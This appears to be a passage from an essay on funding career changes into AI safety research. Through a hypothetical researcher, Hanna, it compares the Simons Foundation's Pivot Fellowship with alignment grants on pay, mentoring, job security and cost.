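The value of a move also depends on who would have done the work otherwise. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds little if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, and suggests asking hiring managers who else they were considering. For Hanna, an evaluator would have to ask the control team that question and ask her old employer who replaced her. If the control team had no other suitable candidate and a capable newcomer took over her interpretability work, her move would have added much more than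 if both teams had been choosing from the same few senior researchers.

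## Fellowships built for established researchers

A grant of $7,000 a month would pay Hanna's rent while she learned AI control, but she would have to find a teacher and her next job herself. The Simons Foundation's Pivot Fellowship gives professors more help with both. Simons Foundation (2022) announced the first seven fellows, and three later classes brought the total to 30. They came from science, mathematics and engineering rather than alignment, and many made a bigger change of field than Hanna would. One went from studying distant galaxies to studying the ocean, and another from pure mathematics to marine microbes.

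The latest call for applications, the Simons Foundation's *Pivot Fellowship* (2026), offers fellows a year in a mentor's lab on full academic-year salary, with $10,000 for research, travel and training. The mentor receives $50,000. The fellow's own institution must approve a year's leave. Fellows may later be able to apply for up to $1.5 million over five years. The table compares these terms with those of the two main alignment programmes.

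| Switching cost | Pivot Fellowship | BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | A year's academic salary | $20,000 to $200,000 in total | No published range |
| Learning a new field | A mentor, who gets $50,000 | Regular talks with a contact at BlueDot | Can pay for a degree, but no mentor in the terms |
| Lost standing | A mentor and a well-known funder behind the move | The funder's name | The funder's name |
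| Risk of having no job | Leave from a faculty post | No post to return to in the terms | No post to return to in the terms |
| Lost research funding | Possible award of up to $1.5 million | No follow-on award in the terms | No follow-on award in the terms, though one recipient got a second grant |

The salary replaces nearly all of a fellow's lost pay, whereas Hanna would have earned 30% less than in industry under the Long-Term Future Fund's usual rule. A professor on a nine-month salary who normally earns summer pay from research grants could still lose some income.

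### What a mentor adds

The fellow and mentor apply separately, and the foundation gives a lot of weight to the mentor's suitability. Hanna would therefore have to convince a control researcher to supervise her before she convinced a funder. That would be a useful test, because if no control researcher wanted to supervise her, she would probably struggle to get a job in the field nine months later.

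Mentors can spend their $50,000 on their own salary, lab staff, equipment or tuition. Lab staff may do much of the teaching. In the Simons Foundation's *Axel Saenz Rodriguez on How Mathematics Can Create More Sustainable Energy* (2026), Saenz Rodriguez, a mathematician at Oregon State University, says that graduate students in his mentors' labs were very generous with their time. He had expected to make a breakthrough right away, but his mentor Oksana Ostroverkhova, a physicist, wanted practical predictions about two-dimensional magnetic materials, and he had only worked on one-dimensional systems. A second mentor, Eric Corwin, ran large simulations that connected Saenz Rodriguez's theory to Ostroverkhova's experiments.

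Hanna could easily make the same mistake about control. If she studied alone, she might spend two of her nine months on a problem that an experienced control researcher would have told her to avoid.

Natasha Blitvic, the mathematician who moved to marine microbes, began with modeling, which she could already do better than her hosts. Her mentor, Roman Stocker, and his group had worked on a field study of how microbes follow chemicals through water, and she built a model that got more information out of the measurements. According to the Simons Foundation's *Pivot Fellow Natasha Blitvic Brings Math to Marine Microbiology* (2026), his colleagues then brought her into other projects. She later co-led one on how bacteria that eat drifting particles survive in parts of the ocean where particles are scarce. Stocker says her presence also helped his group design better experiments.

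Hanna might begin with a control project that searches a model's internal activity for signs of sabotage. Her interpretability skills would be useful from the first week, so the team would benefit from her work while teaching her the rest. This would also reduce the loss of expertise that makes specialists reluctant to move. The approach would work less well for someone whose old methods had no use in the new agenda.

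Fellows also gain some standing. Evgueni Filipov, an engineer who moved from origami-like structures to building materials made with fungus, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Fungi to Qubits, Pivot Fellows Share Findings in Their New Fields* (2025) that the foundation's support gives "much-needed credibility" to such a risky project. A mentor who knows the fellow's work can probably add more credibility than the foundation's support does, since recommendation letters seemed to help doctoral applicants who changed discipline.

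### A job to go back to

The leave requirement costs the foundation nothing extra, but it may be worth more to a fellow than the $10,000 allowance, because a fellow whose pivot fails still has a salary. The foundation also doesn't require tenure. Saenz Rodriguez is an assistant professor, a rank that usually comes before tenure in the United States, and the latest class of eight fellows includes two more assistant professors (Simons Foundation, 2025).

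Professors can also largely choose what they work on when they return. Saenz Rodriguez still belongs to a mathematics department, but he has continued his work on quantum materials and meets twice a month with a university group that includes physicists, chemists and engineers. Hanna's employer pays her to do interpretability, so if it held her job open, she would avoid unemployment but have to return to the agenda she wanted to leave.

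An alignment funder could offer established researchers some security by promising, for example, six more months at $7,000 a month to any recipient who had looked for work in the new agenda and found none. Each claim would cost $42,000. If one recipient in three made a claim, the promise would cost an average of $14,000 per recipient, a third of the cost of giving everyone six extra months. Some people might search less hard for a job because of the promise, so the funder would want to see their job applications.

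### Money for the years after

The later award is meant to support professors who have spent a year learning a new field and may have no grant to pay for research in it. Viviana Acquaviva, an astrophysicist in the first class, won $1.78 million over five years to study carbon in the surface ocean. City Tech's *Viviana Acquaviva Wins $1.78M Simons Foundation Grant* describes this as the programme's first full research award and says it will pay for a graduate student and a postdoc. Diwakar Shukla, who moved from computational chemistry to experimental plant biology, won $1.75 million over five years, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Both sums exceed $1.5 million, presumably because they include overheads.

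At least two of the first seven fellows have won the later award. It is unclear how many of the others applied, and the later classes have had less time to win it.

Shukla's case also shows a risk in relying on one mentor. His first mentor, the plant biologist Stephen Long, has died, and Andrew Leakey, a colleague at the same university, will mentor him in the next phase. If Hanna's mentor left for another employer halfway through her grant, she would need a replacement quickly.

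The Simons Foundation has become more cautious about what it offers fellows. It told applicants in its *Pivot Fellowship Request for Applications* (2024) that fellows "will be invited to apply" for the later award, but by 2026 fellows only "may be eligible". The invitation never guaranteed money, and now fellows can't count on being invited either. A professor with a permanent salary can live with this uncertainty more easily than Hanna could.

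The two-stage design does protect the funder, which can watch someone work in a new field for a year before deciding whether to commit $1.5 million. An alignment funder could do the same with smaller sums, paying for nine months of learning and then offering a year's salary to those who had done well. If Hanna could take that salary to any control team that wanted her, the follow-on grant would both create a position for her and fund it.

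### What the fellows did next

Simons Foundation (2024) announced a class of eight fellows, all of whom presented work at the programme's annual meeting in April 2026. According to the Simons Foundation (2026), Nicole Rust, a neuroscientist who used to study vision and memory, has found monkey neurons whose activity rises and falls with an estimate of the animals' mood. James Wray, a specialist on the surface of Mars, chose to study objects that reach the solar system from elsewhere, and astronomers discovered the third known example during his fellowship.

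The talks are good evidence that an established researcher can do real work in a new field within about a year, but they came too early to show who will stay. The best evidence on that comes from fellows the foundation followed up with later. Blitvic finished her fellowship in August 2025, has been writing up her papers, and has applied to lead a larger collaboration in her new field. Saenz Rodriguez co-authored several papers during his year and intends to build a national research network. Neither has gone back to pure mathematics full-time, but the foundation chose whom to profile, and it had less reason to feature a fellow who had returned to an old subject.

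Several fellows seem to have added a field without giving up the old one. When J. Xavier Prochaska won his fellowship to study oceanography, he told his university, "I'm not going to drop astronomy yet." Julia Hsu learned machine learning because she thought it could speed up her existing research on materials such as solar cells (Simons Foundation, *Taking the Guess out of Guesswork*, 2023). Shukla won the 2026 CoMSEF Impact Award, a leading prize in computational molecular science, for his work on the motion of biological molecules and its applications to plant biology (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, *Shukla selected to receive the 2026 CoMSEF Impact Award*).

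Shukla's prize is encouraging for anyone who fears that changing fields will harm their reputation, because his old field apparently gave him credit for his work in the new one. But a funder that wanted more full-time control researchers would be disappointed if its fellows all still spent half their time on interpretability. The Simons Foundation has less reason to mind fellows splitting their time, since it wants to spread ideas between disciplines, and people who work in both are well placed to do that.

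### People who were already moving

Some fellows had started to change fields before the foundation funded them. UC Santa Cruz's *With Pivot Fellowship, astronomer J. Xavier Prochaska turns to oceanography* (2022) reports that Prochaska had been taking advanced oceanography classes for several years and had begun working with ocean scientists. He thought he already knew roughly as much as a doctoral student with several years of experience.

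The physicist Albion Lawrence had gone further and already written a paper on ocean turbulence with Jörn Callies, who would become his fellowship mentor. *Seasonality and spatial dependence of meso- and submesoscale ocean currents* (Lawrence and Callies, 2022) used satellite measurements of sea level to study how the turbulence changes with the seasons. They wrote it by January 2022, a month before Prochaska saw the fellowship's first call for applications. That September, the foundation named Lawrence a fellow for another project using satellite measurements to study ocean turbulence.

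Lawrence would almost certainly have done some oceanography without the fellowship, but it probably provided more time for it. A professor who fits a new subject around teaching and an old research programme might need four years to do what a full year's leave allows, and might give up first. But counting the fellows who published in their new fields would give the foundation credit for papers like the one Lawrence had already written.

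The foundation's president, David Spergel, makes the more ambitious argument that "scientists who move into new fields have had outsize impact". The latest call for applications gives Marie Curie and Louis Pasteur as examples. But the foundation acknowledges that researchers' papers tend to be cited less after a move. Both claims could be true if most moves turn out slightly worse than staying and a few turn out far better. The examples of Curie and Pasteur don't help much in distinguishing that from luck, because scientists who changed fields and achieved nothing are rarely remembered.

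A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship would be more informative, but with only 30 fellows it could reliably detect only a very large effect.

### What the extra support costs

Columbia University hosted Acquaviva in 2023–24, and its *From Galaxy Evolution to Climate Models* lists the Simons Foundation's funding for the project as $72,000, which equals the $10,000 and $50,000 allowances plus 20% overheads. Adding an illustrative academic salary of $130,000 brings the cost of the year to about $202,000, slightly more than three of BlueDot's average grants.

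At that salary, the first class's fellowships would have cost about $1.4 million in total, while the later awards to Acquaviva and Shukla came to $3.5 million. Those two awards pay for ten years of research between them, so it would be unfair to count the whole $3.5 million as the cost of two career changes.

Most of the cost of the fellowship year is a professor's salary, which an alignment funder wouldn't have to match for Hanna. Her nine months would cost $63,000. Adding a $50,000 payment to her mentor and a $14,000 allowance for the job guarantee would bring the total to $127,000, about twice as much. If plain grants change the plans of a quarter of their recipients, grants with these additions would have to change the plans of half to cost the same per additional move.

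Extra cash might be a cheaper way than a mentor to get a specialist to accept. In the earlier example, the specialist on stipends needed only a little more than $20,000 on top of the $60,000 offer, while a mentor costs $50,000. Paying for a mentor is therefore worthwhile mainly if the mentor makes the specialist better at the new work or helps the funder find out early that the move was a mistake.

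Paying mentors may also do less to attract them in alignment than in a university lab, because so few senior researchers are available. The payment would help more if mentors used it to hire someone for routine work, which would free up time for teaching.

### Whether alignment has an equivalent

Hanna couldn't get a Pivot Fellowship. Fellows must be faculty or hold an equivalent position, and she would have to show that control is a separate discipline from interpretability, which would be hard. The 2026 rules also restrict the new field to astronomy, biology, chemistry, earth sciences, neuroscience, physics or mathematics. Computer scientists can apply, but they can't choose computer science as their new field.

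Earlier fellows did move into machine learning. Albert Keung, a biologist in the first class, chose interpretable machine learning, and Simons Foundation (2023) announced a fellowship for Nabil Iqbal to study neural networks in Amsterdam. Either the rules have narrowed, or the foundation counts some machine learning as mathematics. One recent mentor, the computer scientist Mark Crovella, works on the internals and alignment of language models, although his fellow came to him to classify coastal ecosystems. A physics professor who wanted to enter alignment might therefore have a chance, but the fellowship would again be bringing in a newcomer, not redirecting someone who already specializes in alignment.

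The timetable would be a problem too. Prochaska saw the call for applications in February 2022 and planned to start in autumn 2023, about 19 months later. Someone who thinks only the next 24 months matter would have only five of them left when the fellowship began. BlueDot, by comparison, aims to decide in about two weeks.

Alignment has its own mentored fellowships, such as MATS, but they mostly serve people earlier in their careers. No alignment fellowship from 2025 or 2026 appears to recruit specialists who want to change research agendas and offer them both a mentor and a job afterwards.

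Hanna could try to arrange something similar herself. She could ask her employer for nine months of unpaid leave, find a control researcher willing to supervise her, and apply to BlueDot for her living costs. Unpaid leave probably wouldn't break BlueDot's rule against holding another role, since she would do no work for her employer. But her employer might refuse, especially if an interpretability grant pays her salary and someone still has to do the work. Her supervisor would also be unpaid unless BlueDot agreed to include a fee in her budget.
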